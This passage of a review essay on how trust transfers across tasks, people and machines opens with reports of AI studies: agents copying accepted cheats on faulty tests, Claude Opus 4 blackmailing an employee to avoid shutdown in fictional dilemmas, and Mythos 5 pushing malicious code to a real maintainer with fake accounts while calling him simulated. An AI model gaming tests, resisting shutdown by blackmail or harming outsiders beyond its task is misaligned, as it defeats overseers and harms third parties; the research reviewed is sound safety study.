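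When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted went on to cheat. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. The model was the same throughout, so an evaluator who had tested it only alone would have badly misjudged how it would behave in a team.

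Vaid then tested whether the cheating would continue. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then received a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty the first time. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

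The second task was another programming problem with a faulty test, so the two tasks were more alike than forecasting and sales are. Even between such similar tasks, carry-over depended heavily on the conversation continuing. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, the record never labelled any work as accepted. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A user who catches an assistant cheating has good reason to distrust the rest of that session. It is less clear how far the distrust should extend to a new session, because the new session starts without the context that may have caused the cheating.

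Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

### When good conduct carries over

Developers want good behaviour to spread instead, from a limited set of training situations to all others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to achieve this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, another account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

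Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem mainly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. This was enough for chat assistants, but the good conduct did not extend reliably to agents that could send emails and run programs. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests that offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training are given in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

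| Extra training | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values (about 30 million) | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations (about 85 million) | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because, in that training, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave thoughtful advice, yet the model behaved better when it had to act itself. It also did best on a broader audit of misconduct. Training on dilemmas close to the test could reduce misconduct on the test without reducing it on audits that used different situations.

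A perfect score on a test means less if the developer trained the model on similar material. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its blackmail test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas designed to resemble that test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Someone who trusted Sonnet 4.5 in every other situation because of its blackmail result would have been wrong.

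Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give more reason for optimism in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, which is the easier case.

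Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be true, because the advice data show that carry-over to a very different setting is possible, while Lindsey's experience is that developers can't count on it.

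### What a model says is harmful and what it does

The easiest way to find out about someone's principles is to ask. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May (1927) tested what children knew about morality and found that this was only weakly related to how they behaved. Children who knew that cheating was wrong often cheated anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has now found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in AI.

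In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, then created fake accounts to press him to approve it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

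During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained its conduct. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then gave the model each version and either let it continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

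After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it did so in every sample. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

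Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may transfer better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would let the model continue. They think its most likely motive was to complete the assigned task. If so, the conduct was as much a failure of good will toward third parties as a failure of honesty, and a user satisfied with the work might never notice it.

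They next ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly gave harm or the limits of the task as its reason for stopping, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Their identical scores therefore don't justify trusting them equally where those obstacles are absent.

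A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less and raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't settle the question. They also warn that all their evidence comes from security exercises, so the 60% should not be read as a rate of misconduct in other tasks, such as drafting letters.

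### Why good and bad evidence may not travel equally far

The formula gives good and bad records equal weight because it assumes that competence follows a bell curve. That may be reasonable for skill, but serious dishonesty would not fit that curve if most people never commit it and a few do so repeatedly.

Suppose Helen's letting agency might hire any of 100 freelancers, of whom 70 are honest in everything. Another 10 pad their timesheets but do honest work, 10 keep honest timesheets but claim to have made checks that they skipped, and 10 do both. Those who cheat in either way do it on one job in five, and Helen always finds out when a timesheet is padded. Before she has any evidence about a freelancer, the chance that he or she ever skips checks is 20%.

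If she finds one padded timesheet, the chance rises to 50%, because half of those who pad timesheets also skip checks. After ten honest timesheets, it falls only to 13.5%, and no number of honest timesheets can bring it below 12.5%. The correlation between the two kinds of cheating is about 0.38 in both calculations. A padded timesheet changes the estimate more than honest ones do because padding is rare.

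If cheating were normal, the asymmetry would be reversed. Suppose 70 of the freelancers cheated in both ways, 10 in neither, and 10 in each way alone. A long honest record on timesheets would then raise the chance of honest checks from 20% to 50%, while a padded timesheet would lower it only to 12.5%. This is why Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports are more impressive than they would have been from agents working alone. Most of the OpenAI models in the same position cheated, so its honesty set it apart.

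AI testing gives another reason to treat evidence of good and bad conduct differently, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently once the test ends. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has said that its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos 5 also described a real person as simulated. Yet bad conduct can have a narrow cause, as with the flawed code written for a security class or the accepted cheat that hardly affected a fresh agent. To know how far to extend trust or distrust, someone has to observe the same model in both settings, preferably under the pressures it will face in the second.

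## How people extend trust in other people

A manager will probably call an analyst dishonest if she catches him inflating one expense claim, but say he had a bad week if he gets one forecast wrong. In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer attributed this difference to observers' assumptions about skill and morality.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes a theory of why people judge skill and honesty differently. In this theory, people assume that a skilled person may do well or badly, depending on effort and the difficulty of the task, but that an unskilled person can't do well at all. One good performance is therefore strong evidence of skill, while one bad performance is only weak evidence against it. People also assume that an honest person never cheats, whatever the situation, but that a dishonest person behaves honestly whenever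 it pays or somebody is watching. One dishonest act therefore seems to reveal a person's character, while one honest act shows very little.

This can be sound reasoning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the manager thinks a new analyst is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that skilled analysts get a hard forecast right 70% of the time and unskilled ones 5%. One correct forecast raises the chance that he is skilled from 50% to 93%, while one wrong forecast lowers it to 24%. Suppose she also thinks he is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that honest analysts falsify 1% of their expense claims and dishonest ones 30%. One false claim lowers the chance that he is honest from 50% to 3%, while one true claim raises it only to 59%.

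Her conclusions depend on those rates, though. The schoolchildren sometimes cheated on one test but not on another, which suggests that observers expect too much consistency from honest people. If people think honesty holds in every situation, they will let one lie about expenses count against everything the analyst says, but they will treat a correct forecast as evidence only that he forecasts well.

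### The accountant's apology

Kim and colleagues used the theory to predict when an apology would repair trust better than a denial. A person who apologizes admits guilt but promises to improve. After a failure of skill, people would believe the promise, and the admission would do little harm because people discount single failures. After a dishonest act, the admission would do great harm and the promise little good, so a denial would work better.

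In the first experiment, 200 undergraduate and graduate students, most of them studying business, played the part of a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that, according to her previous employer, she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Depending on the version, she had allegedly done so because she didn't know the tax rules or on purpose. She responded either by taking responsibility, apologizing and saying it wouldn't happen again, or by denying the charge and blaming office politics. The students then rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

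| Alleged reason | Applicant's response | Competence | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Integrity ratings and hiring decisions fit the prediction, but competence ratings were nearly the same whether she apologized or denied the charge. Even when the charge was ignorance, an apology improved the students' opinion of her character but not of her skill.

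In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant before hearing the allegation and again immediately afterwards, before she had replied. The charge of ignorance lowered her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68 and her integrity rating from 5.32 to 3.51. The charge of deliberate cheating lowered her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14 and her competence rating from 5.57 to 3.68. In both cases, the rating for the quality that the charge did not concern fell more than 60% as much as the other rating.

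This doesn't fit well with the idea that a failure of skill makes people doubt only skill. Kim and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected more bad news because the film stopped right after the allegation. In the main experiment, participants heard the applicant's reply. They gave the applicant accused of cheating competence ratings above 5.6, and the one who apologized for her ignorance an integrity rating of 5.32. These ratings are as high as those the pilot group gave before any allegation. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that doubt spreads quickly from one trait to the other at first, then shrinks once people have a clear account of what went wrong.

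In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant guilty or innocent. When she had admitted to a mistake made through ignorance and the board confirmed it, the students rated her integrity at 4.60. When she had denied the same mistake and the board found her guilty, they rated it at 2.62, about as low as if she had cheated on purpose. Her false denial led them to treat a lack of skill as a flaw in her character. D'Cruz's argument about the man who ruins the wiring is similar, because in both cases what people said about themselves damaged trust more widely than the failure itself.

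Applicants who had deliberately cheated got about the same integrity rating whether they falsely denied it (2.72) or confessed (2.63). But the students were less willing to hire those who falsely denied it, giving them a hiring rating of 2.82, compared with 4.07 for those who confessed.

Saying nothing doesn't seem to help either. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) argues that silence, like an apology, doesn't remove the suspicion of guilt and, like a denial, doesn't promise improvement. Two laboratory experiments, with participants from two countries, supported this. In the accountant experiments, though, people judged a stranger from a few minutes of film, and someone judging a colleague of ten years would have much more evidence.

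### What skill is worth when character is in doubt

The surveys of trust at work couldn't show whether great ability makes up for poor character, because ability and good character usually go together. Four experiments with an investment game separated them by pairing people with partners who had every combination of good and bad records on ability and character.

In the first, 328 students each had an imaginary €10 and could pass any part of it to a partner, who then attempted a number puzzle. Solving it multiplied the money by eight, and failing lost it all. The partner had chosen in advance whether to share half the proceeds or keep everything. Before deciding how much to pass on, each student saw how the partner had done on earlier puzzles and whether the partner had shared the money in an earlier game.

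The fourth experiment gave 500 adults ten lottery tickets each. Its one rule change required partners who solved the puzzle to return at least a quarter of the proceeds, so even the less generous ones gave something back.

| Partner's record | Euros passed on, no guarantee | Tickets passed on, a quarter guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and generous | 4.29 | 5.15 |
| Unskilled and generous | 3.11 | 3.79 |
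| Skilled and selfish | 1.98 | 4.79 |
| Unskilled and selfish | 2.06 | 3.29 |

Without the guarantee, investors gave a generous partner €1.18 more if the partner was skilled, but skill made no difference to what they gave a selfish partner. With the guarantee, skill was worth about one and a half tickets whether the partner was generous or selfish. The students in the first experiment were right to ignore a selfish partner's skill, since an investor gets nothing back from a partner who solves every puzzle but keeps all the money. If anything, they gave the other partners too much, because only a partner who was both skilled and generous could be expected to return anything.

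Mayer and colleagues left open whether one low score lowers trust regardless of the others or whether the other scores can make up for it. These results suggest that the answer depends on what protects the trustor. Most employees work under rules and contracts that prevent the worst behaviour, which may be why surveys at work find that ability adds to trust almost regardless of character. The results also qualify Sitkin and Roth's view that rules do little to reduce doubts about values. The rule in this game worked, but it guaranteed investors a profit whenever the puzzle was solved, and few office rules provide such a strong guarantee.

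The game can also show whether people confuse skill with character. The experimenters assigned the two independently, so people who judged them separately should have given unrelated ratings. In the second and third experiments, where partners either shared half or kept everything, the correlations between the two ratings were 0.12 and 0.25 before participants saw how their own partners behaved. Colquitt and colleagues' surveys found much higher correlations, above 0.6, between ability and the other two factors. In the fourth experiment, where the guarantee made selfish and generous partners harder to tell apart, the correlation was 0.49. People apparently let skill influence their view of character more when they had little clear evidence of character.

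### Political agreement and a test about shapes

People also judge others on things other than skill and honesty, such as their politics. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether political agreement affects whom people consult on a subject unrelated to politics.

The American participants saw a series of coloured shapes and had to decide whether each was a "blap". They were supposed to learn which features blaps had, but the experimenters had chosen the blaps at random. Mixed in with the shapes were political statements to agree or disagree with, such as one about whether a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four computer programs, which were presented as other people and represented by pictures of animals. After each shape, they also learned who had been right. Two of the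 programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance.

Participants saw each program judge 20 shapes. They then judged 120 new ones themselves, this time without feedback. For each shape, they gave an answer, chose which of two programs to consult, saw its answer and could change their own. They had been told that their bonus depended on their performance, so they had a reason to consult the accurate programs.

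The table gives the results of the first experiment, with 97 participants, and then the second, with 101. If people had no preference, they would have consulted each program 25% of the time.

| Program's politics and accuracy | Rated skill (of 100) | How often consulted | How often people changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% | 62%, 58% |
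| Like-minded, random | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% | 57%, 45% |
| Opposed, accurate | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% | 58%, 52% |
| Opposed, random | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% | 42%, 41% |

Political agreement raised participants' ratings of a program's skill by 9 to 13 points, while being right about 80% of the shapes instead of 50% raised them by 4 to 7. Participants rated the like-minded program that was guessing above the accurate one that disagreed with them about politics, a statistically significant difference in both experiments. They also consulted the guessing program more often, but that difference was significant only in the first experiment (p = .038, against .11 in the second).

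Marks and colleagues found in two experiments that political agreement mattered more than accuracy when people chose whom to consult, but slightly less when they decided whether to change their answers after hearing the advice. They measured each effect by the share of variation it accounted for once the other effects were set aside. For the choice of adviser, political agreement accounted for 26% and 20% in the two experiments, and accuracy for 20% and 12%. For changes of answer, political agreement accounted for 9% in both experiments, and accuracy for 11% and 13%.

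A statistical analysis suggests that participants preferred to consult like-minded programs partly because of the agreement itself and partly because they rated those programs as more skilled. The higher skill ratings accounted for all of the like-minded programs' extra influence. These participants to some extent used like-mindedness to judge competence, even though they had seen direct evidence of competence.

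The study probably exaggerates how much politics matters compared with accuracy. To reach the second stage, participants had to identify which programs shared their politics in at least 11 of 12 comparisons, and more than a third failed in each experiment. Participants did not have to pass a similar test on accuracy. The results therefore come from people who had paid close attention to politics but might not have noticed which programs were good at the shape task. The shapes also followed no pattern, so participants couldn't tell a good answer from a lucky one by looking at it.

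Someone who thinks his political views are right might reasonably take agreement with them as a sign of good judgment, and so as a weak reason to expect good judgment about other things. He has little other evidence before he has seen anyone judge a shape. Once he has seen the program judge twenty shapes, its record should count far more than its views on the voting age.

### Whom children ask

Young children have to take most of what they know on trust, and psychologists have studied how they choose whom to believe. In a typical experiment, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another gets them wrong. The two adults then give different names for an object the child has never seen.

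Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005) found that four-year-olds believed the adult who had been right before, while three-year-olds were less discriminating. Children also preferred to learn how to use an unfamiliar object from the adult who had named things more reliably. This is a fairly small extension of trust, because somebody who knows what things are called probably also knows what they are for.

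Patricia Brosseau-Liard and Susan Birch (2010) found that five-year-olds expected an adult who named objects correctly to know more facts of other kinds and to behave more kindly. Four-year-olds generally didn't. The guess about facts is sensible, since people who know many words tend to know other things too, but a good vocabulary is a poor reason to expect kindness.

Children can also distinguish between kinds of knowledge, especially when different people have different skills. Tamar Kushnir and her colleagues (2013) introduced three- and four-year-olds to one adult who knew the names of things and another who could mend broken toys. The children asked the first adult about names and took broken toys to the second. Donna Lutz and Frank Keil (2002) had already found that even three-year-olds have some idea what a doctor and a car mechanic would each be good at.

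Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six in three meta-analyses. Children preferred knowledgeable informants, and they also preferred informants with attractive social qualities. Both effects were medium to large. When the more knowledgeable person was less appealing, three-year-olds showed no reliable preference for knowledge, but children aged four to six still preferred the more knowledgeable person.

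Five-year-olds may look wiser than the adults in the shape experiment because their task was easier. The children usually saw one person who was nearly always right and another who was nearly always wrong about things the children already knew, whereas the adults had to tell 80% accuracy from 50% on a task that made no sense. Most of the experiments with children also force a choice between two people, so they show whom a child prefers but not how much the child trusts either.

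### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such benefit, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Many people took him seriously because of what he had achieved in chemistry.

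In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls people like Pauling epistemic trespassers because they are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. On his account, expertise requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and a trespasser lacks one or both. He argues that experts who realise they are trespassing have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence for doing so.

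Ballantyne considers three defences an expert might give for judging questions in another field. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is fair if the field is astrology. The second is that the expert's own field settles the question conclusively, though if it did, specialists would probably have stopped arguing about it. The third, which he expects to be among the most common, is that the expert's skills carry over. In reply, he cites research on learning, which finds that people often fail to apply a skill when the context changes slightly. In one study, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't do similar sums on paper. He adds that people who know little about a subject are often bad at noticing how little they know, so an expert's confidence in another field doesn't show that their skills have carried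 over.

His advice is mainly for the expert who is tempted to speak, while a listener needs to know how the outsider compares with whoever else is available. In an experiment by Samuel Wineburg, which Ballantyne also describes, historians and high school students tried to work out what happened at the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Historians of America did best, but historians of other places still did better than the students because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. Someone who wanted to understand the battle would have been right to believe a historian of France over a bright sixteen-year-old, but not over a specialist in the American Revolution.

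Several replies to Ballantyne are more generous to outsiders. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that experts are entitled to cross into other domains more often than Ballantyne allows. Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide which experts a subject belongs to, and objects that Ballantyne overlooks the good that intruders might do. That objection is fair for research, where one outsider's correct idea can outweigh many wrong ones. It is less helpful to a patient deciding today whether to take vitamin C, who can't wait to find out whether Pauling is right.

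Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders often have relevant skills and evidence, but that this isn't enough to justify them. They must also know whom to defer to and how, which includes taking the specialists' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously. Even listeners who aren't experts can check whether an outsider does this. An economist who writes about epidemics might explain what epidemiologists believe and why she disagrees on one point, or she might simply call them incompetent. She deserves more credit if she explains, even from a reader who can't follow the mathematics. Pauling's accusations of fraud would have counted against him on this test.

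Listeners can also ask whether a specialist has checked the outsider's work. Ballantyne compares this to a right of way over someone else's land. If a specialist tests an answer and finds it sound, the outsider has more reason to believe it. That specialist might hold unusual views, so approval from one is weaker support than approval from several.

Some questions have no single field of specialists to defer to. Ballantyne's example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Every specialist who answers it is partly an outsider. It would be a mistake to dismiss a geologist's answer for that reason, but her claims about the rocks deserve more trust than her claims about the fossils.

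### When people keep domains apart

People seem to separate domains most easily when a different person represents each one, as the toy-mender and the word-expert did for the children. A parent who knows a plumber and an electrician hardly has to think about whom to call. The choice is harder when one person offers to do both jobs, because the parent then has to hold two opinions of him. If he ruined the wiring, that mistake is fresh in the parent's mind when deciding whether to trust him with the plumbing.

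Separate evidence about skill and character also helps people judge the two separately. The investors in the game had one record of puzzles and another of sharing, and they judged skill and character almost independently when those records were clear. The students who had just heard an allegation against the accountant had no evidence of how widely it applied, and they rated her lower on everything.

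Strong feelings probably make it harder to keep trust in one area separate from trust in another, although the shape experiment alone can't show this. Its participants cared about politics and had no reason to care about blaps, but they also found politics much easier to follow. Marks and colleagues suggest testing whether a shared taste in music or books has the same effect. Repeating the experiment with shapes that follow a real rule would also be useful. If people then consulted the accurate programs whatever the programs' politics, the main problem would be that it was hard to see which ones were good at the task.

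That would be only partly reassuring, because people mostly seek advice on matters they can't judge well themselves. A patient seldom knows her surgeon's complication rate, but she soon notices whether he is pleasant and shares her political views.

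## How trust spreads between the parts and tasks of machines

A new car may have cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, a system that steers it back into its lane, and another that brakes before a collision. If the cruise control brakes hard on an empty road, the driver has to decide whether to trust the lane-keeping system less too. Researchers speak of component-specific trust when people judge each part by its own record, and of system-wide trust when they judge all the parts alike. The owner of a household robot faces a similar question about tasks if they have seen it load a dishwasher but never carry soup.

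### One unreliable gauge among several

Early experiments suggested that people judge each part of a machine separately. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which volunteers could run by hand or leave to a computer. When one subsystem occasionally failed, volunteers' trust in it could fall without affecting their trust in the other two.

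Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 36 people to watch two gauges for faults while also following a moving target, as if flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable at detecting faults. The participants seemed to form a single estimate of how reliable the whole system was. Someone who did this with one perfect aid and one 75% reliable aid would treat both as about 88% reliable, and so would check the perfect aid too often and the other too seldom.

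With only two gauges, one unreliable aid made up half of the system, so later experiments added more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better when given information and feedback about the aids, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit when deciding whether to agree with them.

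In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) studied people's trust in automated aids for eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The unreliable aid lowered people's trust in the other seven, whether it raised false alarms or missed real failures, but false alarms lowered it more. This may be because a false alarm sends the operator to check a gauge that turns out to be fine, so the error is hard to overlook.

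*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes a flight-simulation experiment in which people who adopted system-wide trust did worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones.

### Oxygen masks and landing gear

Trust can also spread to parts people have never seen working. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot blamed the automation, while the others read about an uneventful flight. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car, and for some, its low-fuel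 light came on when the tank was almost full.

In both studies, people who read about a failure also trusted the other devices less. Reading about a failure accounted for 37% of the variation in trust in the first study and 33% in the second, with other effects set aside. The drop was larger for some devices than for others. In a similar airline scenario, *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft* found that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

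Rice and colleagues also looked for traits that predict who loses trust. Age, gender, education and experience with automation did not predict it. The only useful predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. But participants answered that question after reading the scenario and rating the devices, so their loss of trust may have affected their answers.

A passenger who learns that an aircraft's oxygen masks failed can reasonably trust its landing gear somewhat less, because the same airline maintains both. Suppose automated devices are right 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the reliabilities of two devices on the same aircraft have a correlation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a passenger who hears that one device failed once, and knows nothing about the other, should lower their estimate of the other's reliability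 from 90% to 87%. If the first device had been right only 35 times in 50, the estimate should fall to 82%.

But an operator who has also seen the second device succeed 50 times in 50 should expect it to be right about 95% of the time, compared with 98% if she had never seen the bad one. As with the contracts Sam checked for Helen, a long direct record outweighs evidence from elsewhere. The gauge results are therefore harder to defend than the passengers' caution, at least after many trials.

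It also shows a problem with the two terms. Lopez and colleagues count any influence between parts as system-wide trust, which puts the operator who sensibly lowers her estimate by 3 points in the same group as one who can't tell the parts apart.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether experienced operators would do the same. They put 13 active and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). In each of six scenarios, a pilot monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone made errors in four of the scenarios, and none did in the other two.

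The faulty drone increased the pilots' mental workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable drones. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no clear difference.

Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate spread of distrust. If the faulty drone lowered trust in the others by half the standard deviation of the pilots' changes in trust, a simple before-and-after comparison of 13 pilots would miss the effect about six times in ten. The pilots clearly distinguished the bad drone from the good ones, but they may still have lost some trust in the good ones that the study could not detect. Lyons called for replication and warned against relying on a single study.

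The study had no comparison group of students in the same simulator. Even if the pilots did judge each drone separately, the reason could be their experience, the realism of the task or the particular errors the drone made.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to help ordinary users separate the parts of a system by giving each part its own voice. In their experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room, and the assistant admitted each failure.

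The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 before and after the faulty period.

| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room, whereas with one voice it changed for all four rooms and rose for the three that worked. Lopez and colleagues take this as evidence that four voices promote component-specific trust and one voice promotes system-wide trust. Their interpretation fits their definition, but the rise in trust is the opposite of what happened with the gauges, where the bad aid made people trust the good ones less.

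It is also doubtful that four voices were better for the users. After the fault, students with one voice trusted the working rooms about 44 points more than the living room, while those with four voices trusted them only 18 points more. The students with one voice therefore had better resolution, in Lee and See's terms, and their trust in the three perfect rooms was also closer to the level their performance justified. Lopez and colleagues mention that these students may simply have been calibrating their trust better.

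Trust was low at first because the students had seen little of the automation. They used it for only about a third of the jobs, so by the end of the first 12 rounds they had seen it work about four times in each room. Trust may also have risen later because the single assistant had admitted its failures in the living room. This may have made its reports of success in the kitchen more believable than those of a kitchen assistant with its own voice, which had never admitted a failure. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

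The number of voices did not significantly change how often students used each room's automation. Both groups used the living-room automation less once it became faulty, so students in either group could act on the difference between the rooms.

### From one robot task to the next

Users have less evidence for judging a robot that does several jobs than for judging a set of gauges, because they may have no record at all of how the robot does its next job. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested what people infer from the jobs they have seen. Their 32 participants watched a real robot picking up objects and moving around a room, and a virtual self-driving car parking and handling junctions.

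For each machine, participants first sorted twelve tasks by kind and difficulty. They rated their trust in the machine on three of these tasks, from 1 to 7, then watched it attempt two others. It either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were mild, such as the robot failing to grasp an object. Participants then rated their trust in the machine on the three unseen tasks again.

Trust carried over mainly between tasks of the same kind. In the household experiment, participants' trust ratings for a task they had not seen differed from their ratings for one they had watched by 0.28 points on average when the tasks were of the same kind, compared with 1.78 points when they were of different kinds. One participant trusted the robot with a can of crisps because the can was shaped like the bottle the robot had already picked up. Watching the robot pick things up also changed trust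 in its ability to move around the room, but by a smaller amount.

After participants saw the car succeed, their trust also spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust ratings for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from those for the task they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. This makes sense because a car that can join a busy roundabout can probably manage an empty one, but the reverse is less certain. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

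Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of another kind. General trust accounted for between a quarter and just over a third of the variation in trust in the other kind of task. Asking people only whether they trusted the robot would have mostly measured their trust in it to do tasks like those they had just watched.

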